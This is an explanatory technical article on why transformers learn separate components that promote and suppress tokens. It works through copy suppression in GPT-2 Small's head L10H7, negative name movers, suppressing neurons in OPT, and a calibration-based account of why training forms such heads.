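# Why gradient descent learns separate suppression and promotion circuits in transformers

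## How a transformer raises and lowers a token's score, and what needs explaining

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model gives each one a score for the next position. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use in experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) and a block of neurons called an MLP layer.

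Researchers studying the internals of transformers have found components that raise a particular token's score and later components that lower it again. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the phrase "All's fair in love and". Components in the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love", which has just occurred. A later attention head then lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. Gradient descent, which adjusts all the network's weights in small steps to reduce its prediction error, produced both the earlier components and the later head. It is an open question why it would produce some components that overshoot and another that corrects them, when a single well-adjusted component might seem to be enough.

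### Every component adds to one running sum

At each position in the text, the network holds a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small. The vector starts as the sum of two learned embeddings, one for the token at that position and one for its place in the sequence. Each attention head and each MLP layer reads the vector, computes an output and adds that output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. The stream does no processing and is simply the sum of everything written so far, so a component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding the opposite vector.

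After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into scores. The unembedding holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score, its logit, is the dot product of that direction with the final stream. Since the final stream is a sum, the logit is a sum as well:

logit of "love" = (embedding · direction of "love") + the sum, over all heads and MLP layers, of (output · direction of "love")

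Each term is one component's direct effect on "love", meaning what the component adds to the logit through the unembedding, leaving out its influence on later components. The term is positive if the component's output points along the direction of "love" and negative if it points against it. GPT-2 rescales the final stream before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the terms add up exactly only if we hold that factor fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses unscaled dot products for this reason and reports that attempts to correct for the rescaling gave similar results.

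The summed score can favour the correct token even when no single term does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, analyses a one-layer transformer that correctly predicts the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". Of the three paths to the output, the direct path from the input favours " Mrs", the path through attention favours "ely", and the path through the MLP layer favours "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, so it has the highest total. The largest weight from "IN" directly to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This does little harm because the other paths lower that score enough that "utions" has little chance of being predicted.

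### Lowering one score is the same as raising all the others

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The model turns them into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

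Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Adding 2, for example, multiplies each exponential and their sum by e², which cancels. "Lowering" a token is therefore only meaningful relative to the other tokens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| | "love" | "war" | "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
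| Probabilities at the start | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Logits after lowering "love" by 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Logits after raising "war" and "hate" by 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Probabilities after either change | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |

The two changes give identical probabilities, and so an identical loss (if "war" is correct, it falls from 1.41 to 0.55). An observer can't tell from the output which one took place. Suppression therefore has to be defined relative to a baseline, usually the mean logit over the vocabulary, rather than by the raw logit alone. Promotion means raising a token's logit relative to that mean, and suppression means lowering it. In the example, "love" starts 1 above the mean and ends a third below it under either change. Researchers often subtract the average from the unembedding beforehand, so that the sign of a direct effect shows whether it promotes or suppresses the token.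 McDougall and colleagues ran their experiments on weights simplified in this way, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

Lowering one token's score in a vocabulary of 50,257 is equivalent to raising the other 50,256 by the same amount. With only three tokens, the choice between these descriptions would be little more than bookkeeping, but with a vocabulary this large, suppression is a much simpler description. The two descriptions also suggest that the component needs very different information. To promote "war" after "All's fair in love and", it needs the information that this proverb ends in "war". To suppress "love", it needs only the information that "love" is the current top prediction and appeared a couple of words back. McDougall and colleagues give an example from real web text, a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords. After the second "Adobe",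 the model leans towards predicting a third, and a component can lower that prediction without any information about passwords.

When a token is suppressed, the probability it loses is spread over all the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. In the table, "war" and "hate" both become about 2.35 times as likely, so "war" stays e times as likely as "hate". A component that suppresses "love" therefore doesn't favor "war" over the other remaining tokens. For "war" to replace "love" as the most likely token, the rest of the network must already have ranked it second.

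### How heads and neurons write to the sum

An attention head does two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues show that one can study them separately. The QK circuit (for query and key) decides where the head attends. It compares the stream at the current position with the stream at every position up to that point, and produces a set of attention weights that add up to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) decides what the head writes. It is a fixed matrix that converts the content of an attended position into a vector for the residual stream. Put together, the head's output at position i is

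the sum, over positions j up to i, of A(i, j) × OV × x(j)

where A(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j and x(j) is the stream at position j. Once a head has settled how strongly to attend to a given token, the effect on the logits depends on that token alone.

Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The column for "love" lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends to "love", and the entry in the "love" row of that column is what it adds to the logit of "love" itself. A head is a copying head if these entries, one for each token, are mostly positive, which means it usually raises the logit of the earlier token it attends to. Copying is common. In a one-layer model without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of 12 heads as significantly copying,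 using a summary statistic they call imperfect.

Some heads copy more selectively. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe induction heads, which search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise that token's probability. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". The proverb has no such pattern, since "and" has not occurred before. The early prediction of "love" rests on a cruder regularity, roughly that words which have appeared once tend to appear again.

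A head that suppresses a token works like one that promotes it, except that its OV table has negative entries where the input and output tokens are the same. McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression as a process in which earlier components predict a token that appears in the context, a later head attends back to that token, and the head then writes against the token's direction. The later head can find the token because the prediction is already in the residual stream, where its QK circuit can match it against the words of the text. The best-studied case is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small.

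MLP neurons are simpler in one respect, since each takes input only from the stream at its own position. The neuron computes an activation from that input and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the activation. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on every logit per unit of activation, so the effect is linear in the activation. Neurons, too, can promote some tokens and suppress others. MLP layers are hard to study because the activation is a nonlinear function of the stream and because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

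### How researchers measure a component's effect

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if the network stopped there. Applied after the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, it can show an early preference for "love" that the final output no longer has. Applied to a single component's output, it gives that component's direct effect. It is less reliable in early layers, where the stream may hold information in a form that the unembedding cannot decode, and in some models its predictions make no sense until well past the middle layers.

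To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the network, and records how the loss or the logits change. Wang and colleagues found that replacing the output with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of comparable texts and so removes only the information that varies across those texts.

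Their test task, indirect object identification (IOI), recurs throughout the work on opposing heads. Each test sentence introduces two people and breaks off just as one of them gives something to the other. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", which has appeared once, and the tempting wrong answer is "John", which has appeared twice. The usual measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. This difference is convenient because adding a constant to all logits doesn't change it, but it doesn't show whether one name's logit went up or the other's went down. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small had an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and it ranked the correct name above the other in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of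 the correct name was still only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on this task by replacing its contribution to the output with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names, leaving the other heads unchanged. Their measure includes effects that pass through later MLP layers, so it is a little broader than the dot product above. Only a few heads, all in the final layers, made a large difference. Some raised the correct name's score relative to the other name's, and two lowered it.

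Ablating a head gives a different number, because it also changes what later components write. If a researcher removes the head that copies "love", a later suppressing head has less to suppress and writes less. The logit of "love" then falls by less than the copying head had been adding, so anyone who looked only at the total change would underestimate both heads.

### The puzzle

Suppose a copying head adds an amount a to the logit of "love", and a later head subtracts b. If we count only these direct effects, the output depends on a − b alone, so on a single sentence, one head that added a − b would give the same probabilities and the same loss. Any advantage of using two heads must come from how they behave across many different texts, or from how easily gradient descent finds them.

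Training could have corrected excessive copying without a second component in at least three ways. These are the combined alternatives, because each builds the correction into components the network already has. Any explanation of separate circuits must account for why training did not produce one of these instead.

Gradient descent could have shrunk the copying head's output. This would work for "All's fair in love and", where adding 2 less to the score of "love" gives "war" the same 57.6% as in the table above. But the model uses the same weights for every text. In an article about a person with a rare surname, copying the surname is often right, and a weaker copying head would do worse.

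Gradient descent could have trained the head to attend to "love" where a repetition is likely and to attend elsewhere after "love and". But a single head can be this selective only to a limited extent. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head in a one-layer model stores what it learns in two factors, one linking the attended token to the current token and one linking the attended token to the output. If such a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Heads in deeper models receive richer information, and it is unclear how much of this limit still applies to them.

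It could also have lowered the model's confidence globally by scaling down all the logits. Halving the logits in the example brings "love" from 66.5% to 50.6% and "war" from 24.5% to 30.7%, which lowers the loss when "war" is correct. But "love" still ranks first, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes their order. The scaling also flattens predictions in which the model was rightly confident.

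These drawbacks suggest that a separate suppressing component would be useful, but they don't show that training needed one, since a large network could use all three remedies together, each in moderation. McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why language models form these components. They also warn that the reason a head forms during training may differ from the main way it lowers the loss afterward. For example, a head that reduces overconfidence in the finished model may have started out doing something else.

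The network represents each feature, or property of the text, as a direction in its vector. In superposition, it stores more features than the vector has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another and some overlap. Interference is the unwanted activity that appears on one feature's direction when a feature with an overlapping direction is active. The weight that raises "utions" after "IN" looks like a result of this overlap, because the model has to represent a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens in a stream of 256 dimensions.

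There are three possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The first is that copying is right often enough to be worth learning but produces overconfident mistakes, so a component that removes the excess confidence lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues suggested something similar when they speculated that the negative heads in their task help the model "hedge". The second is that, because of superposition, promoting one token also promotes others with overlapping directions, and suppression corrects this. The third is that, because every component only adds to a shared sum, it may be easier for gradient descent to build a separate correction than to rework a copying head that many other predictions already depend on.

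## What has been found inside trained models: copying heads and heads that undo them

The most detailed evidence for a separate suppressing component comes from L10H7, the head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to predict "love" after "All's fair in love and". McDougall and colleagues studied the head's behavior on ordinary web text, then analyzed its weights, and finally deleted everything it does except copy suppression.

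### L10H7 step by step

The text came from OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the data on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head and looked at the completions (single next-token predictions) where this raised the loss. The 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total benefit. They sampled from this 5% and counted a case as copy suppression only if it met three conditions:

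- a token from the context was among the model's ten most confident predictions at the point where the stream enters the head, as read by the logit lens
- that token was one of the two to which the head attended most
- that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three. But the sample included only the head's largest effects, so it can't show what the head does on the rest of the text. The weights are more informative about that because they are the same for every text.

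McDougall and colleagues began with the head's OV table, which lists what L10H7 adds to every logit when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. A randomly chosen logit would be among those ten about once in 5,000 times. For 98.86% of tokens, the token's own logit is in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "that".

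For this calculation, McDougall and colleagues replaced each token's raw embedding with the embedding after it has passed through the first MLP layer, because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to get a token's identity mainly from there. When they deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after that layer, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Real text is messier, since the head spreads its attention over several tokens and each position also carries information about its surroundings. The result still holds fairly well. In 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most. When it lowered another token more, that token was usually a form of the same word, such as its plural.

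Copy suppression also requires the QK circuit to pick out a word that the model is about to repeat. To test this, McDougall and colleagues set the current position's input to the unembedding direction of a single token, simulating a stream that predicts that token. They then computed how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token itself scored highest. If the stream after "love and" points towards "love", "love" is the word in the proverb that best matches it.

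McDougall and colleagues found evidence that the head responds to the model's predictions and not just to repeated input. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so the head might only match a word with earlier copies of the same word, whatever the model is predicting. When the researchers tested this by putting the representation of an input word on both sides of the comparison, the match became much poorer.

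The match between prediction and word only partly determines the head's attention. In an earlier version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each word using only the part of the stream along that word's unembedding direction, which recovered 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% when they added the directions of related word forms and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. Some other part of the stream also affects the head's attention, but they aren't sure what it represents. On the indirect object task, the heads that write the prediction also write this other part, so it may be another sign that copying has occurred.

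### How much of the head's effect is copy suppression

To quantify the whole mechanism, McDougall and colleagues designed a copy suppression-preserving ablation. It removes everything a component does except one hypothesised function and measures how little damage results, whereas normal ablation removes the whole component.

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token in the context, and the ablation changes that sum in two steps. First, at each position, it uses the logit lens to rank the context tokens by how strongly the model is predicting them there, keeps the vectors from the top 5%, and replaces the rest with averages. Second, it reduces each remaining vector to its component along the attended token's unembedding direction, and keeps that component only if it is negative. In the proverb, the head can still lower the logit of "love", but it can't write anything else from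 "love", and it contributes only average values from "fair" and "in".

McDougall and colleagues compared the model's output probabilities with and without this restriction using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText and divided by the same average for a baseline, in which they replaced the head's entire direct effect with its mean:

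effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression left) / (average divergence with the direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it can write about gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes in other directions. On the 1% of completions where removing the head matters most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the head's effect.

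Although L10H7 scores highest, many other heads in the last three layers also keep more than half of their effect under the same restrictions, so a high score would be weak evidence without the results from the weights. The score also depends heavily on the measure. It is 82% for the net change in loss, but only 45% for the size of the change on each completion, regardless of sign. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the net figure. Copy suppression therefore reproduces the head's average benefit well, but reproduces its effect on individual completions much less well.

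The direct effect of L10H7 raises the loss on almost as many completions as it lowers it. The head helps on average because the decreases outweigh the increases, but the benefit is small. Removing its direct effect raises the loss by about 0.01, from a baseline of about 3.03. This isn't unique to suppression. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and L8H10 and L9H5 are harmful on more than half, though both help on average. An explanation of the suppressing head therefore needs to show only that its average effect over the training text is beneficial and that training would find it, not that the head is usually right.

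McDougall and colleagues' account also doesn't predict when the head will suppress a word or how much it will lower that word's logit in a given sentence. It only identifies which word the head will suppress if it acts.

### Earlier sightings on narrow tasks

Other researchers had already found L10H7, but only on artificial tasks, where its behaviour seemed counterproductive. Wang and colleagues found it on indirect object identification, in sentences where "Mary" is the correct name and "John" the repeated one. Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, account for most of the increase in the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers. On average they give 59% of their attention to the correct name, and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the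 name's logit, so the paper calls them negative name movers.

They confirmed the difference between name movers and negative name movers from the weights. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five outputs. For each name mover, it was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the test. The name was then among the top five in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head.

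On this task the negative heads lower the score of the right answer, and the evidence from web text suggests a simple reason. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which already appears in the context, so L10H7 lowers it just as it lowers "love". In support of this, McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output increases the negative heads' attention to the name, and that the negative heads' effect on this task depends entirely on the name movers. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top prediction. Judged on this task alone, the negative heads look harmful because the researchers built it entirely from sentences in which copying a name is correct, whereas in ordinary text the repeated word is often wrong.

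Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by promoting the token that came next the first time. According to McDougall and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues also noticed heads that do the reverse, finding where the current token occurred before and suppressing the token that followed it. McDougall and colleagues called these anti-induction heads and suspected that they were also doing copy suppression. Once an induction head has predicted the next token of the sequence, a copy suppression head can match that prediction to the token's earlier occurrence in the context and suppress it.

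McDougall and colleagues tested the idea by scoring each head on how much it directly suppressed the correct name on the indirect object task, and on how much it suppressed the correct next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The heads came from GPT models, the Pythia family (open models often used to study training), and SoLU models, which have a different activation function in their MLP layers. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, they report a strong correlation between the two scores but give no coefficient. In the earlier version of the paper, they note that L10H7 ranked first on both.

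Random sequences contain no names and no grammar, so a head that suppresses on both tasks can't rely on the details of either. This is good evidence that these heads use a general mechanism, but weaker evidence that all anti-induction is copy suppression, because the correlation leaves out any head that lowers the correct token on one task and raises it on the other. In a similar comparison using ordinary web text, McDougall and colleagues found some heads that show only one of the two behaviours.

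### How far the pattern extends

McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three most negative on the indirect object task. They also found copy suppression in Pythia models of up to about six billion parameters, though it was weaker there. Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and its developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. So copy suppression can form without dropout or a shared matrix, although a shared matrix may make it stronger.

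McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression heads in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but their direct effects were much smaller. Some of these heads suppressed copied tokens in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. On the indirect object task, there was no division between heads that promote the correct name and heads that suppress it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread each behaviour over more of them. If so, the sharp contrast between name movers and negative name movers may be partly a feature of small models.

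A negative head can also help a model choose the correct answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found one active negative head, L19H1, in GPT-2 Medium on the indirect object task. In a sentence about Matthew and Robert that ends "Robert gave a ring to", L19H1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the model's score for "Robert", the wrong answer. By their measure, it contributes more than any other head to the model's preference for the correct name. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, also report heads that lower the score for the repeated name in fully trained Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

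These heads clearly suppress a word from the context, but they may not be copy suppression heads, since the definition requires earlier components to have already predicted the word. Merullo and colleagues traced the signals that direct L19H1's attention and found that they mostly come from different heads than the signals that direct the name movers. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers and the negative heads both attend to the correct name. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the larger model has room to control the two kinds of head separately.

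They then looked at the same head on another task, Colored Objects. The model reads a solved example, then a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but chooses the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads that matter most on this task, 25 are also among the most important on the indirect object task. L19H1 is not one of those 25. It accounts for only about 1% of the preference for the correct colour, and it attends mostly to the first token of the text, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is idle.

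Merullo and colleagues then forced L19H1 to divide its attention between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 78.1%. This shows that the head's OV circuit suppresses colours as readily as names. On this task, the head had lacked a signal for where to attend. The result doesn't show that the model reuses the head on the task, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong.

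### Neurons that promote and suppress at once

The evidence so far comes from attention heads. In MLP layers, the same component often both promotes and suppresses. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. An OPT neuron's activation is zero or positive, so it is easy to record which inputs activate it.

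They searched the first half of each network for token detectors, neurons that respond to particular tokens whatever came before. A neuron qualified if no more than a handful of tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons.

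Voita and colleagues then used the unembedding to see which tokens each neuron raises and lowers. In the 66-billion-parameter model, a detector for "weather" in layer 5 raises "patterns" and "conditions", which often come after that word, and lowers "weather" itself. A detector for "school" in layer 10 raises "district" and lowers "school" and "schools". More than 80% of the token detectors lower the tokens that activate them. A vector pointing in a random direction would do so about half the time. The detected token isn't always among those that the neuron lowers most.

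Voita and colleagues contrast this with the view they attribute to Geva and colleagues, whose 2021 and 2022 papers described MLP layers as building a prediction by promoting candidates for the next token. On that view, the current word fades from the stream because later layers add other information on top of it. Geva and colleagues looked only at the tokens each neuron raises most, so they couldn't have found suppression among the tokens it lowers most. The promotion they described is real and also appears in the OPT neurons, but it doesn't rule out suppression by MLP layers.

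The neuron evidence has limits too. It rests on the direction in which the neurons write, which is weaker evidence than measuring the effect of removing them. The neurons also sit in early layers, where the unembedding is a less reliable guide to what the residual stream contains.

Still, the result shows that training can put promotion and suppression into one component. A neuron's output vector changes only in size, so the "weather" neuron can't raise "conditions" without lowering "weather" in fixed proportion. This works because both changes nearly always improve the prediction after "weather".

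But the neuron raises one token and lowers a different one, whereas L10H7 lowers the same token that the copying heads raise. No single neuron of this kind could both raise and lower the same token, because if its output vector points away from "weather", it lowers "weather" whenever it is active.

A similar restriction applies to attention heads, because attention weights are never negative and the OV matrix is the same for every text. Suppose a head lowers "love" when it attends to a position whose stream encodes only that the word there is "love". Attending less will weaken that effect, but no amount of attention will turn it into promotion. A head could copy a word in one text and suppress it in another only if the stream at that word differed between the texts in a way that changed the OV matrix's output. Otherwise the two effects require two heads. This follows from the formula for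 a head's output, not from any experiment, and it leaves unexplained why the network doesn't simply copy less.

### What kind of separation the evidence supports

There is good evidence that GPT-2 Small uses separate attention heads to promote and suppress the same token. The name movers promote "Mary" and L10H7 suppresses it at the same position in the same sentence. The weights, attention patterns and ablations all support this. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia show enough of the same pattern to rule out an accident of one training run, but the results from Llama 2 are a reason not to assume that the division stays this clean as models grow.

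Different heads carry out copying and suppression in GPT-2 Small, but the two are closer to successive steps of one computation than to independent mechanisms. L10H7 has its own weights, but on the indirect object task it depends on the name movers to produce the prediction it suppresses. The suppressing heads also depend on one another. After L10H7 has lowered a prediction, there is less left for L11H10, in the next layer, to lower, and if a researcher removes L10H7, L11H10 often makes up part of the difference. McDougall and colleagues estimate that up to half of L10H7's indirect effect passes through L11H10.

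There is also no good evidence that a network divides as a whole into promoting parts and suppressing parts. The OPT neurons do both. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that L12H3, a head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name, also writes directly against the tokens it attends to. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a mixed case in the middle layers of a model. When the text negates a term such as "Europe", attention mostly builds up a representation of the negated meaning, and less often it lowers related words such as "Europeans". Both effects are strongest at layer 14, but this doesn't show whether the same heads produce them.

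In at least some models, training produces heads that copy words from the context and heads in later layers that partly undo the copying. The same training often combines promotion and suppression in a single neuron, so the fact to explain is narrower than a general split between the two.

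## First explanation: the training loss rewards correcting overconfident copying

The simplest explanation for a head that suppresses "love" is that the rest of the network predicts "love" more often than it occurs, so lowering the word's score reduces the training loss.

### How the loss pushes a logit down

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for a single prediction is

loss = log(sum over all tokens k of e^z(k)) − z(correct token)

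where z(k) is the logit of token k. Suppose we raise the logit of one token, t, by a tiny amount. The first term grows at a rate of e^z(t) divided by the sum, which is the probability p(t) that softmax gives to t. The second term changes only if t is the correct token, and then it lowers the loss at a rate of 1. So

gradient with respect to z(t) = p(t) − 1 if t came next, and p(t) if it did not

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. In the three-word example, the model initially assigns probabilities of 66.5% to "love", 24.5% to "war" and 9.0% to "hate". If "war" is correct, the gradients are 0.665 for "love", −0.755 for "war" and 0.090 for "hate". A training step therefore raises the logit for "war" and lowers the other two, lowering "love" much more than "hate".

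Over many texts, the ones and zeros average out to a frequency:

average gradient = average predicted probability − observed frequency

If the model gives "love" an average probability of 30% in some set of contexts, and "love" comes next in 20% of them, the average gradient of the loss with respect to the "love" logit is 0.10, so training pushes that logit down. If the two percentages match, there is no net push.

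Training changes logits by adjusting weights, and each weight affects many logits in many contexts. The gradient for a weight is the sum of the prediction errors on those logits, each multiplied by how much the weight moves that logit. Training therefore strengthens a component that lowers the logit for "love" if the model overpredicts "love" in the contexts where that component is active, even if the model predicts "love" correctly on average. But the same error also pushes the copying head that raised the logit to raise it less. The gradient explains why something in the network should lower the logit, but not why a separate head should do it.

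### Overconfidence in general, or copying in particular

McDougall and colleagues list three theories of why negative heads form and call all three speculative. One applies only to models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The other two are versions of the training-loss explanation.

The more general version is that negative heads reduce overconfidence of any kind. If the model gives a token 95% probability and is right, the loss is only 0.05, so raising the token's logit can't reduce the loss by more than that. If it is wrong, each further unit of logit adds almost 1 to the loss. The frequent small reductions and rare large increases cancel exactly if the model is right 95% of the time, so training lowers the logit only when the model's confidence exceeds the true frequency.

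The narrower version is that negative heads undo naive copying. Most words are more likely to appear again once they have appeared, which McDougall and colleagues call the "update property". Heads in earlier layers might learn this as a crude rule, and negative heads might then form to suppress the resulting predictions. This version doesn't require extreme confidence, because a model that gives a repeated word a 30% probability when the right figure is 20% is already copying too much.

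The narrower version fits L10H7 better. The head suppresses words by attending to them, so it acts mainly on words already in the text. A general remedy for overconfidence should also suppress words that have not appeared. The general version could still be correct, since copying could be the main source of overconfidence in GPT-2 Small.

The function words that L10H7 fails to suppress don't distinguish the two versions either. McDougall and colleagues point out that these words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors, which may make the model less confident about them, and that they lack the update property, so there is no naive copying to undo. To tell the versions apart, they suggest using saved copies of a model from when a negative head was just forming to find the texts where the head lowered the loss most. If the model already gave the wrong token a probability near 1 in those texts,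 that would favour the general version.

Wang and colleagues come close to the general version by suggesting that the negative name movers help the model "hedge", preventing a very high loss when it makes a mistake. Their task couldn't test this, because copying the name is always correct in it, so hedging can only do harm.

Wang and colleagues did find sentences in which the model makes such mistakes more often. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives Mary something, so that both names appear twice. GPT-2 Small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original task. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They built these sentences to exploit how the model detects repeated names, not to study the negative heads.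 The results show that name copying can fail on fairly ordinary text, but not that the negative heads reduce the loss when it does.

### Why not just copy less?

The main objection is that training could correct excessive copying by weakening the copying heads. An example with invented numbers shows when this would be enough and when it would not.

A token's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 3 to a token's logit adds 3 to its log-odds. Suppose a token starts at log-odds of −3, and two copying heads respond to different cues in the text. Each head adds 3 to the token's logit when it fires.

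| | Neither fires | One fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in the model | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted probability | 4.7% | 50% | 95.3% |
| True frequency | 4.7% | 50% | 60% |
| Log-odds that would be correct | −3 | 0 | 0.41 |

Each head is exactly right when it fires alone, but when both fire, the model counts overlapping evidence twice. Its expected loss is then 1.25 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), compared with 0.67 for a prediction of 60%.

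No single rescaling of the two heads can fix this. For the prediction to be right when both fire, each head would have to add 1.70, but then the prediction when only one fires would fall to 21%. If the two cases are equally common, the best compromise is for each head to add about 1.97, which gives 26% when one fires and 72% when both do. We could fit both cases by raising the starting point to −0.41 and having each head add 0.41, but the model would then give the token a 40% probability whenever neither head fired, which for most words is nearly all the time.

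Now suppose a later component reads the running total, subtracts about 2.6 when the total reaches 3, and does nothing otherwise. Every prediction in the table then becomes correct. Averaged over the cases where at least one head fires, the loss is 0.97 with the original heads, 0.76 with the best compromise and 0.68 with the later correction. Weakening the copiers achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement. The objection is therefore right that training should reduce the copying, but no choice of strength for the copiers can achieve the rest.

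At the compromise strength, the model underpredicts the token by 0.24 when one head fires and overpredicts it by 0.12 when both do. The overprediction counts double in the gradient for the heads' shared strength because both heads are writing to the logit, so the two errors cancel and training stops adjusting that strength. A component that is active only when both heads fire gets a gradient only from the overprediction, so training still pushes it to lower the token's logit. Once it does, the heads' shared strength can grow back towards 3.

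In this example, the copiers end up stronger because a suppressing head exists. The suppressing head may therefore partly cause the overconfident copying seen in a trained model, even if some overconfidence existed before it.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove a result that supports the case for a later correction. For predictions with two possible outcomes, a function that sees only the model's output can lower cross-entropy or a similar loss exactly when the model is not perfectly calibrated. A model is perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. If predictions of 95% come true 60% of the time, for example, replacing 95% with 60% lowers the loss.

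They also show that minimising the loss doesn't guarantee calibration if the model is too simple. Their example is logistic regression, in which the log-odds must be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The input is a single number, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for one outcome and from −1 to 3 for the other. Any number between −1 and 1 is equally likely to have come from either outcome, so the correct probability is 50% across that range. Logistic regression can only produce a steadily rising curve, and even the best one is badly calibrated. The two copying heads have the same limitation, because their log-odds rise by the same amount with each head that fires.

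Błasiok and colleagues argue that deep networks can avoid this limitation because a few extra layers can compute a simple correction to the output. If training has already made all the easy improvements of this kind, the network should be calibrated. They present this as a heuristic argument, not a theorem about gradient descent.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the idea to language models and to the meanings of whole answers. It predicts that models trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated if they can easily predict their own distribution of answers before responding. In question-answering experiments, base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, were calibrated in this sense, and instruction tuning systematically broke the calibration. This is good evidence that the original training produces calibration, but it doesn't identify the components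 responsible.

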